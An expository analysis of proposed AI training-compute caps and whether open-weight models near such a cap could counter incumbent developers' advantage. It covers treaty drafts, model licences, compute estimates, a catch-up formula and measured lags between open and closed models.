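# Open-weight models near a compute cap as a counterweight to incumbent AI developers

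## Compute caps, open weights and the argument that joins them

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Researchers who fear that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe have drafted several such limits since 2023, largely because computation is easier to measure than danger. A cap also affects competition. An incumbent is a developer that already has frontier models (the most capable of their time), customers and large chip capacity when the cap takes effect. It may be able to keep selling those models while the law stops anyone else from building equivalents. Entrenchment is the lasting advantage that such a restriction gives incumbents.

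Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are one possible remedy. If strong models at or near the compute cap were free to all, newcomers would have less need to train their own.

### What a cap counts

Current AI models are neural networks, which are in practice very long lists of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the network does its task well. Floating-point operations, or FLOP, measure the total arithmetic in a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast chips work. The totals are so large that developers and regulators write them as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is ten times as much computation as 10^24.

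Training begins with pre-training, which gives a model its general knowledge from a large and varied body of data and has historically taken most of the computation. Post-training is any further training of an existing model, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, and fine-tuning on examples of a particular task. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Inference is running a finished model to produce answers.

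Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Across many training runs, researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as computation increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Compute predicts practical abilities less reliably, since some appear abruptly and post-training can add others with little extra compute. For that reason, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, recommends using a threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny.

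Existing law has mostly followed that approach. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required reports from 10^26. Neither banned anyone from training a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for international agreements, which start lower, with first thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Many of these proposals also begin with oversight, and only some add a cap in the strict sense, a level above which all development must stop.

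### Three proposals for a cap

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote an early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It set a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21 FLOP and a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP. Between the two, developers and users would have to show that they followed safeguards such as information security and outside audits. Above the Moratorium Threshold, states would prohibit development, deployment, transfer, possession and use. States would meet at least once a year to review the limit, since better algorithms would let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computation.

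In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a cap a thousand times higher, starting at 10^27 FLOP, which he described in March 2025 as more than any existing system had used. He would also limit the speed of running a model to 10^20 FLOP/s and require reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. His unusually inclusive accounting counts the base model's computation toward a fine-tuned model's total, and counts the computation of the larger model that supplied the training data toward a distilled model's total. A newcomer who builds on someone else's weights would therefore have most of the allowance already used up if the original model was near the cap.

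The most detailed draft is from November 2025 and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

- No one may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
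- No one may carry out a post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. This covers pre-cap models, meaning those trained before the cap took effect and still allowed in use, because the draft classes any later training of them as post-training.
- Runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance reports, covering code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They may use only techniques on an approved list.

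Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. This is the largest cluster that could stay outside monitored facilities, and MIRI's *Summary* compares it to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose models, on spreading training across scattered sites, and on designing and manufacturing better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which is banned. Signatories could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Scher and colleagues call these restrictions regrettable but necessary. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability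 falls by a factor of three each year, so a cap on computation alone would gradually stop working.

| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Lower thresholds | Existing models above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | Regulation from 10^21 FLOP | Possession and use prohibited |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Cap also covers outputs, so hosting them would breach it |
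| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | Monitoring and approval from 10^22 FLOP | May stay in use |

### Why a cap may entrench incumbents

The last column of the table matters most for competition. Under Miotti's treaty, incumbents would lose their larger models, as would everyone else. Aguirre's cap also applies to anyone who hosts a model, and if no one has passed 10^27 FLOP when it takes effect, no incumbent will have a forbidden model to keep. The worry about incumbents keeping their models applies most strongly to the MIRI draft, which lets existing services such as ChatGPT continue.

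Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and MIRI's summary cites an estimate of about 30 above 10^25. An incumbent that owns a model above 10^25 could lawfully keep selling a product built with ten times the computation that any newcomer may use under the cap.

A compute cap also limits incumbents. Without one, the richest developers can keep extending their lead by training larger models, whereas a cap holds their next model to the same limit as a rival's. A cap might therefore freeze a lead that would otherwise have grown. Whether that harms competition depends on what would have happened to the lead without the cap, and in an uncapped market a newcomer is at least legally free to try to overtake the incumbents by spending more on training.

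The research limits make a frozen lead harder to close. If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency continued, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match an old one trained with 10^25 after about two years, and the head start would gradually disappear. Scher and colleagues want to stop those gains for safety reasons. To the extent that they succeed, they also remove a newcomer's main lawful way to catch up through its own training. The post-training rule leaves a more limited way to make progress. An incumbent could still improve its old model with runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, subject to approval, and so could anyone else who holds the weights of a comparable model.

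Outsiders do hold some model weights. Scher and colleagues expect that developers will have openly released the weights of many models trained before the cap, and they concede that no one could feasibly stop people from using them. Large modifications would be easier to prevent, because they require clusters that inspectors can watch.

### Open weights, open source and paid access

Most people use the leading AI systems as customers. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters and offers access through an app or a paid interface, so it can raise the price, change the model or turn a customer away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how the same power serves safety, since a host can watch how people use a model, limit the rate of requests, update safeguards and revoke access. The host loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads, and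 that same loss makes a firm building on the copy independent of its supplier.

Open source requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that requires the parameters, the code used in training, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many open-weight developers publish the parameters but little about the data, so others can run and adapt the model but cannot reproduce it. Under a compute cap, the missing information could save a newcomer years of trial and error if the model is below the limit. It would be of little use for a model above the limit, since no one could lawfully repeat the training run.

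How freely a model is released depends on its licence. The Llama 2 licence of 2023 allowed commercial use, with an exception aimed at Meta's largest rivals. Any company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before the model's release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Later Llama licences kept the clause. It hardly affects newcomers, because the threshold applies only at release, and a firm that passes it later keeps its rights to that version.

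Other terms in the Llama licences affect newcomers more directly. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' outputs to improve other language models, which ruled out distillation. Meta lifted that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, on condition that the name of any model improved this way begin with "Llama". In 2025, Meta did not license Llama 4 to individuals and companies based in the European Union, although European customers could still use products that others had built on the model.

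The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence. The licence is a few sentences long and lets anyone use, change and sell the work, provided that copies keep the copyright and licence notice. Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, both released in 2025, use Apache 2.0, which is almost as permissive. It requires those who alter files to mark the changes. It also explicitly grants users the contributors' patent rights, which a user forfeits by suing over patents in the work. Neither licence contains a limit on users, a territorial exclusion or a ban on distillation, and neither obliges the developer to release anything further.

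A firm that hopes to compete with an incumbent can get a useful model under a Llama-style licence, but the supplier wrote the terms with its own position in mind. An MIT or Apache licence gives the firm something close to ownership of its copy. The argument that open weights offset a compute cap is most plausible when the best released models carry an MIT or Apache licence.

### The argument in four premises

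Put in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A released model will match what incumbents offer.
2. Holding such a model is enough to compete.
3. Someone will keep releasing such models.
4. The cap regime will allow it.

If all four hold, newcomers can sell products comparable to the incumbents' without training a large model themselves, and a cap does little to entrench anyone. The argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, newcomers would have inferior products if the open-weight model were weak, or if they could not lawfully obtain a strong one.

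Research on the first premise measures lag, the number of months an open model takes to match a closed model's score, and gap, the difference between their scores on one date. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes a shrinking gap in ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote on competing answers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further, claiming that developers have reached frontier capability without very large pre-training runs, so the cost of such runs no longer protects incumbents. An endnote qualifies this with a projection by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI would probably return to larger pre-training runs for GPT-6. If large runs hardly matter, however, a cap on them gives incumbents little protection, and open weights have less to offset.

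On the second premise, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that open weights lower barriers to entry and counter the concentration of AI in a few well-resourced firms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* lists similar benefits. Lowering a barrier is a weaker claim than removing it, though, and neither work says that open weights are sufficient. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* provides some market evidence, citing a finding that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace move with their relative price and capability, which is consistent with buyers treating them as substitutes. Aguirre doubts the premise, pointing out that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the operating system market even though free alternatives have existed for decades.

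The third premise rests mainly on extrapolation. According to research cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the numbers of open-weight models and their developers have both grown faster since 2023 than the numbers of closed models and their developers. But that growth happened without a cap, when a developer could give away one model and plan to train a better one. The number of open releases needed also depends on how strict the cap is. If a strict cap held the frontier still, one strong release could serve newcomers for years, whereas under a looser cap they would need a steady supply.

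The fourth premise is the most disputed. The disagreement is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says in its subtitle that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it seeks to protect. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* accepts open release for less capable systems but opposes it for the top tier. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats the benefits of openness as real but insufficient to decide whether any particular frontier model should be released. Scher and colleagues tolerate the use of weights already in circulation because they see no way to prevent it, but this does not commit them to permitting new releases.

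None of these works states all four premises together. Aguirre comes closest, because he considers open models specifically as a remedy for concentrated power in a world where caps are already in force. He objects to this remedy on the second and fourth premises. He would give open-weight models no exemption from safety rules, and he would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. To spread the benefits of AI, he instead favors public and nonprofit developers, payment for the people whose data trains the models, and public shareholdings in AI companies.

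## What it means for a released model to be near the cap

The case for open weights as a remedy depends on there being a released model at or near the cap. "Near the cap" can mean three things, and a model can be near it in one sense but far from it in another.

In one sense, a released model is near the cap if its training compute was close to the limit, such as 9 × 10^24 FLOP under a cap of 10^25 FLOP. This matters for future supply because other developers can lawfully repeat or improve on a training run only if it is under the cap.

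A model is near the cap in capability if it is almost as good as the best model anyone could train under the cap. Compute is a weak guide to this, since methods and data keep improving. Meta's Llama 3 70B (April 2024), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) and Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot, each used more than half the compute that a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks, they score 123, 129 and 148 respectively, even though the newest used the least compute. For scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released about eight months apart, differ by 8 points.

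Customers care about a third comparison, between the released model and the best model they can still buy. If the law lets models from before the cap stay in service, the best one may have used far more training compute than the cap allows. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 152. If a cap had taken effect the next month and exempted existing models, newcomers offering K2.6 would have competed against a stronger model, no matter how close K2.6 was to the cap.

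### Estimates of training compute

Developers of closed models seldom disclose how much compute they used, so most figures come from outsiders. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, describes two main methods. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and a utilization rate, which is typically 30 to 50 percent. The other works from the model's design, and Epoch AI's researchers prefer it when they have enough information:

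training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters. For example, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

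The table lists Epoch AI's estimates in order of compute, with three possible caps marked between the rows. Each estimate has a label that indicates its 90 percent interval, which extends in either direction by a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative".

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | Open | 5.5 × 10^23 | Confident | – |
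| **Cap of 10^24** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | Open | 2.5 × 10^24 | Likely | – |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Open | 3.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 141 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | Open | 3.5 × 10^24 | Confident | 140 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 142 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 141 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148 |
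| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | Open | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | – |
| **Cap of 10^25** | | | | | |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | Confident | 129 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
| **Cap of 10^26** | | | | | |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | Closed | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | Closed | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 138 |
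| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 |

The figures for closed models are the least certain. GPT-5's interval runs from about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, so it could be above or below the two higher caps. The dataset has no compute figure for several newer closed models, including GPT-5.5. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately, so some models would have higher totals than the table shows under a cap that counted all training together. A regulator would need developers' own records to decide whether a model near a cap had exceeded it.

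The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is easier to check. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*, DeepSeek's 2026 report on the V4 models, gives 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens. These figures imply at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

Kimi K3 came out in mid-2026, too late for the dataset. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, but no token count. If Moonshot used as many tokens as it did for K2, training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it used 32 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4, training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. K3's training compute was therefore probably close to 10^25 FLOP or above it, though this is a rough estimate.

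### Caps of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26

Every open-weight model in the table except gpt-oss-20b exceeds the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. They describe DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b as only slightly above it, but each took four or five times the permitted compute to train. Since no one could lawfully train another model on that scale, the supply of large open models would be fixed unless the owner of a closed pre-cap model chose to publish its weights and the regime allowed it.

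A model's built-in knowledge ends with its training data, so the stock of released models would slowly become dated. Post-training could partly update them. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for a post-training run is about 1.7 percent of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. That is enough for ordinary fine-tuning but perhaps not for the kind of training that produced R1. DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model further. R1 scores 7 points higher than V3, and Epoch AI's rounded compute figures for the two differ by about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

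New models under a 10^24 cap would start from a much lower level. Google's Gemma 2 9B, released in 2024, used 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP and scores 120, below GPT-4. A developer using current methods would do better. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their threshold to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. But a model could use all the compute the cap allows and remain far behind the pre-cap models that incumbents sell.

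A cap of 10^25 would fall within the range of compute used to train the largest open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 used 58 percent of that amount. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an estimated 97 percent, although the stated uncertainty runs from about 10^24 to 10^26. No one could train another model with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, but newcomers would lose little, since Kimi K2.5 outscores it by 19 points with less than a sixth of the compute. Open developers could keep replacing their models with better ones of similar size. Of the three levels, this is the one at which "open-weight model near the cap" best describes strong models that already exist.

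A cap of 10^26 is about 17 times the training compute of Kimi K2.5 and about 10 times that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Llama 3.1 405B comes closest to the cap among the open-weight models in the table, at 38 percent, but it has the lowest score of the open models with scores. An incumbent could use the rest of the allowance for a new closed model. Open weights would then offset the cap only if someone paid for a much larger training run and released the result.

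To reach the cap in three months, a developer would need about 130 chips ($4 million) if the cap is 10^24, 1,300 chips ($40 million) if it is 10^25, and 13,000 chips ($400 million) if it is 10^26. These estimates are scaled up from Scher and colleagues' example of a sixteen-chip cluster and exclude buildings, staff, electricity and failed experiments.

The date of the cap matters as well as its level. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. If the trend continues, there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Each year of delay in imposing the cap would let incumbents build more models that newcomers could not lawfully reproduce.

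### The catch-up formula

Newcomers might also catch up by training their own models with better methods. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what once took g^t times as much compute. It matches an older, larger model when g^t equals the ratio of that model's compute to the cap. Solving for t gives:

years to catch up = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

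GPT-5's training compute, estimated at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is 66 times a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a model trained at the cap would catch up with GPT-5 in ln(66) / ln(3), or 3.8 years. At sixfold a year, it would take 2.3 years. These periods are measured from when GPT-5 was trained, so some of the wait may be over before the cap begins.

| Cap (FLOP) | Model to match | Compute ratio | Years at 3× a year | Years at 6× a year |
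|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10^24 | GPT-5 | 66 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 10^24 | Grok 4 | 500 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 10^25 | GPT-5 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10^25 | Grok 4 | 50 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 10^26 | Grok 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The row for Kimi K2.5 shows how long the stock of open models would stay fixed under the strictest cap. If research continued at the threefold rate, developers could legally train a model equivalent to K2.5 about a year and a half after its release. From then on, newcomers would have a continuing supply of new models at that level.

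Research restrictions could increase every figure in the table. If they reduced the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5, it would be about ten years before a 10^24 FLOP training run could match GPT-5. If they stopped all progress, g would be 1 and newcomers would never catch up by training.

At the threefold rate, each threefold error in the estimate of the incumbent's compute also moves the answer by one year. The interval for GPT-5 is so wide that the 3.8 years could be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.9. The formula also uses compute to measure how good the older model is, which overrates inefficient models. Grok 4 has the largest training run in the table but scores below GPT-5, so matching Grok 4's performance should take less time than matching its compute.

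### How fast training efficiency improves

The threefold rate is the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. One developer claims a slightly lower rate. According to Kimi's announcement of K3, changes in architecture, data and training methods brought an improvement of about 2.5 times over K2, which Moonshot had released roughly a year earlier. No independent measurement confirms that number. At 2.5 times a year, reaching GPT-5 from a cap of 10^24 would take 4.6 years.

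Pairs of models in Epoch AI's data allow a rough check of the sixfold yearly rate in the table. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, used 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a ninth of the compute used for GPT-4 two years earlier. That is a threefold gain per year, which is an underestimate because Gemma 3 scores 5 points higher than GPT-4. But the figure for GPT-4's compute could be off by a factor of ten. With that error alone, the yearly gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than ninefold, a range that includes the table's rate.

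Other pairs suggest much faster progress. Gemma 3 27B also outscores Llama 3.1 405B, which is less than eight months older and used 16 times as much compute. Compounded over a year, that would be about an eightyfold gain in compute efficiency. This reflects the inefficiency of Llama 3.1 405B more than the pace of research, since Qwen2.5-72B matched its score two months later with a fifth of the compute. A rate calculated from two models depends heavily on how efficient the older one was for its time.

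The rate also depends on who is improving. Followers can study published methods, learn from a leader's mistakes and train on its outputs, so they may need far less compute to reach a capability than the first developer did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and, speculatively, 4 × 10^25 for o1. The followers' rate is the relevant one for a newcomer under a cap. Overall, the evidence supports a gain of around 2.5 to 3 times a year as a cautious assumption, but does not settle how much higher the rate could be.

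### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the incumbent's model doesn't change after release, but in practice incumbents benefit from better methods too. Epoch AI points out that if both sides gain equally, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. A cap weakens this objection because it also limits the incumbent's next training run, but permitted post-training would still let the incumbent keep improving its old model.

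Incumbents would also keep an advantage in research. The caps apply to individual training runs, but AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. If the regime permits those experiments, a company with ten times as many chips can try far more ideas before a run at the limit. It can also use its stronger pre-cap models to help with the research, and Epoch AI expects such help to matter more over the next few years.

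Efficiency may improve more slowly at the scale a cap permits, because some innovations save proportionally more compute in larger runs. One example is the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A rate of improvement measured on the largest models could therefore be too optimistic for a newcomer limited to 10^24 FLOP.

Distillation, by contrast, could shorten the wait. Epoch AI tentatively judges that it narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, but the evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation accounts for at most that saving, because the developers also made other improvements. If distillation cut the necessary compute by a factor of four, the ratio of GPT-5's training compute to a cap of 10^24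 would fall from 66 to about 17, and the wait at the threefold rate would fall from 3.8 years to about 2.5.

Even this adjustment may count the gain from distillation twice. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from its Claude models, and if it is right, the efficiency of recent open models already includes some of that gain. Incumbents could also reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, leaving newcomers with weaker models to distill from. Epoch AI also doubts that a model distilled from one a hundred times its size could retain the same broad range of abilities.

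## How closely released models have followed closed ones, 2024 to 2026

Actual releases provide a check on the catch-up formula, which starts from training compute. Open-weight developers have spent years trying to match closed ones with less compute. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model performed on par with closed models from about a year earlier, as lead researcher Ben Cottier told TIME. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after that version came out. Later estimates of the lag range from about two months to ten, and much of the spread comes from the choice of test.

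### How Epoch AI measures the lag

No single benchmark can rank models from 2023 alongside models from 2026, because the old tests are now too easy and the new ones would have defeated the older models. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by fitting one statistical model to the scores from many benchmarks. Each AI model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability:

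expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores at once. It can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

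Epoch AI's scores shift when it refits its statistical model to new results. The updated DeepSeek-R1 was 10.4 points behind GPT-5 in the October 2025 table and 7.8 points behind in the May 2026 table, although neither AI model had changed.

For each day, Epoch AI finds the best open-weight model available and the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI repeats the fit on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and treats the open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed one in at least 5 percent of them.

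By this method, open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a gap of about 7 points. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points. The first period covers almost three years and the second only five months, so the difference is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

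The 5 percent rule favors open models. If Epoch AI requires the open model's own score to be higher, the 2026 lag grows from four months to six. The longer lag fits better with the 8-point gap in scores. According to Epoch AI, the closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a rise of 8 points takes about seven months. Six months is therefore the better estimate of how far ahead an incumbent's product is.

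### Private questions and cyber tests

Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public benchmark. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to public benchmarks.

Public benchmarks may understate open models' lag behind closed ones by almost a factor of two. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in the first half of 2026 reached a given score about 4 to 6 months after closed models when the questions were public, and about 8 to 10 months after when they were private. The lag is measured from when the first closed model passes a score to when the first open model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to pass certain scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open model to pass them, 4.3 months later.

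Several weaknesses in the data could exaggerate the private figure. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and closed developers' servers receive the questions in the ARC-AGI puzzle tests whenever someone tests their models. Either could have raised closed scores. To protect private questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Many of the older scores are developers' own claims, and deciding which crossings to count took judgment. But even private benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can mark, and closed developers have more business customers to learn from, so the lag in everyday work could be longer than any benchmark shows. Later comparisons may be sounder. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports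 that the testing firm Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that developers cannot train on most of it.

The lag on cyber tests falls between the public and private figures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

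Longer attacks were harder for the open models. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the strongest closed model on cyber tasks even at release. AISI gives these simulations less weight because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance.

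AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's cyber index gave a lag of 6 to 7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next release, as the best open-weight model by then. The two organizations use different tests, so the lag did not necessarily grow over the summer. Closed models had improved sharply in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI had cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

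Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar lag of about seven months on a very different task, a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

### From Llama 3.1 to Kimi K3.1

The table compares each of six open-weight releases with one closed model it had passed and one it had not. The first three rows use the October 2025 edition of the index, and the others use the May 2026 edition.

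| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | Had passed | Was still behind | Months since the model ahead came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 128.1 | GPT-4, Jun 2023 (122.1) | GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.4) | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 132.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jun 2024 (130.0) | o1-preview, Sep 2024 (134.6) | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 139.6 | o1-preview, Sep 2024 (134.6) | o1, Dec 2024 (140.6) | 5.3 |
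| Qwen3-235B, updated | Jul 2025 | 145.8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 (142.0) | o3, Apr 2025 (147.3) | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | o3, Apr 2025 (147.3) | GPT-5, Aug 2025 (150.0) | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 (150.0) | Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 (153.5) | 5.0 |

The last column applies on the day of release. After that the lag grows by a day every day until another open model arrives.

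How far Llama 3.1 405B lagged behind closed models depends on which one it is compared with. It came out 16 months after GPT-4 but only ten weeks after GPT-4o, which it almost equaled. Closed models had improved little between those two releases. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to OpenAI's focus on making GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o cheaper and faster than GPT-4. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o on their combined score, with 94.1 against 95.5.

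Then OpenAI's reasoning models advanced the frontier again. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into eras that each begin with such a jump, and they measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, the updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. That trend is based on three eras and depends on their choice of starting models. They also measure the time to reach a fixed target, and closed developers had released o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by the time the updated R1 matched o1-preview.

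Sources also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking or growing. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from nearly ten months for DeepSeek-V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. Measured by threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks, however, the lag was shortest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown since. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has also said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Both trends can come from the same history because the measures give different lags for the same model. DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, about seven months behind in Cloutier and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o, and 3.4 months behind in the table above. A change of a few months in either direction is smaller than the differences between these measures.

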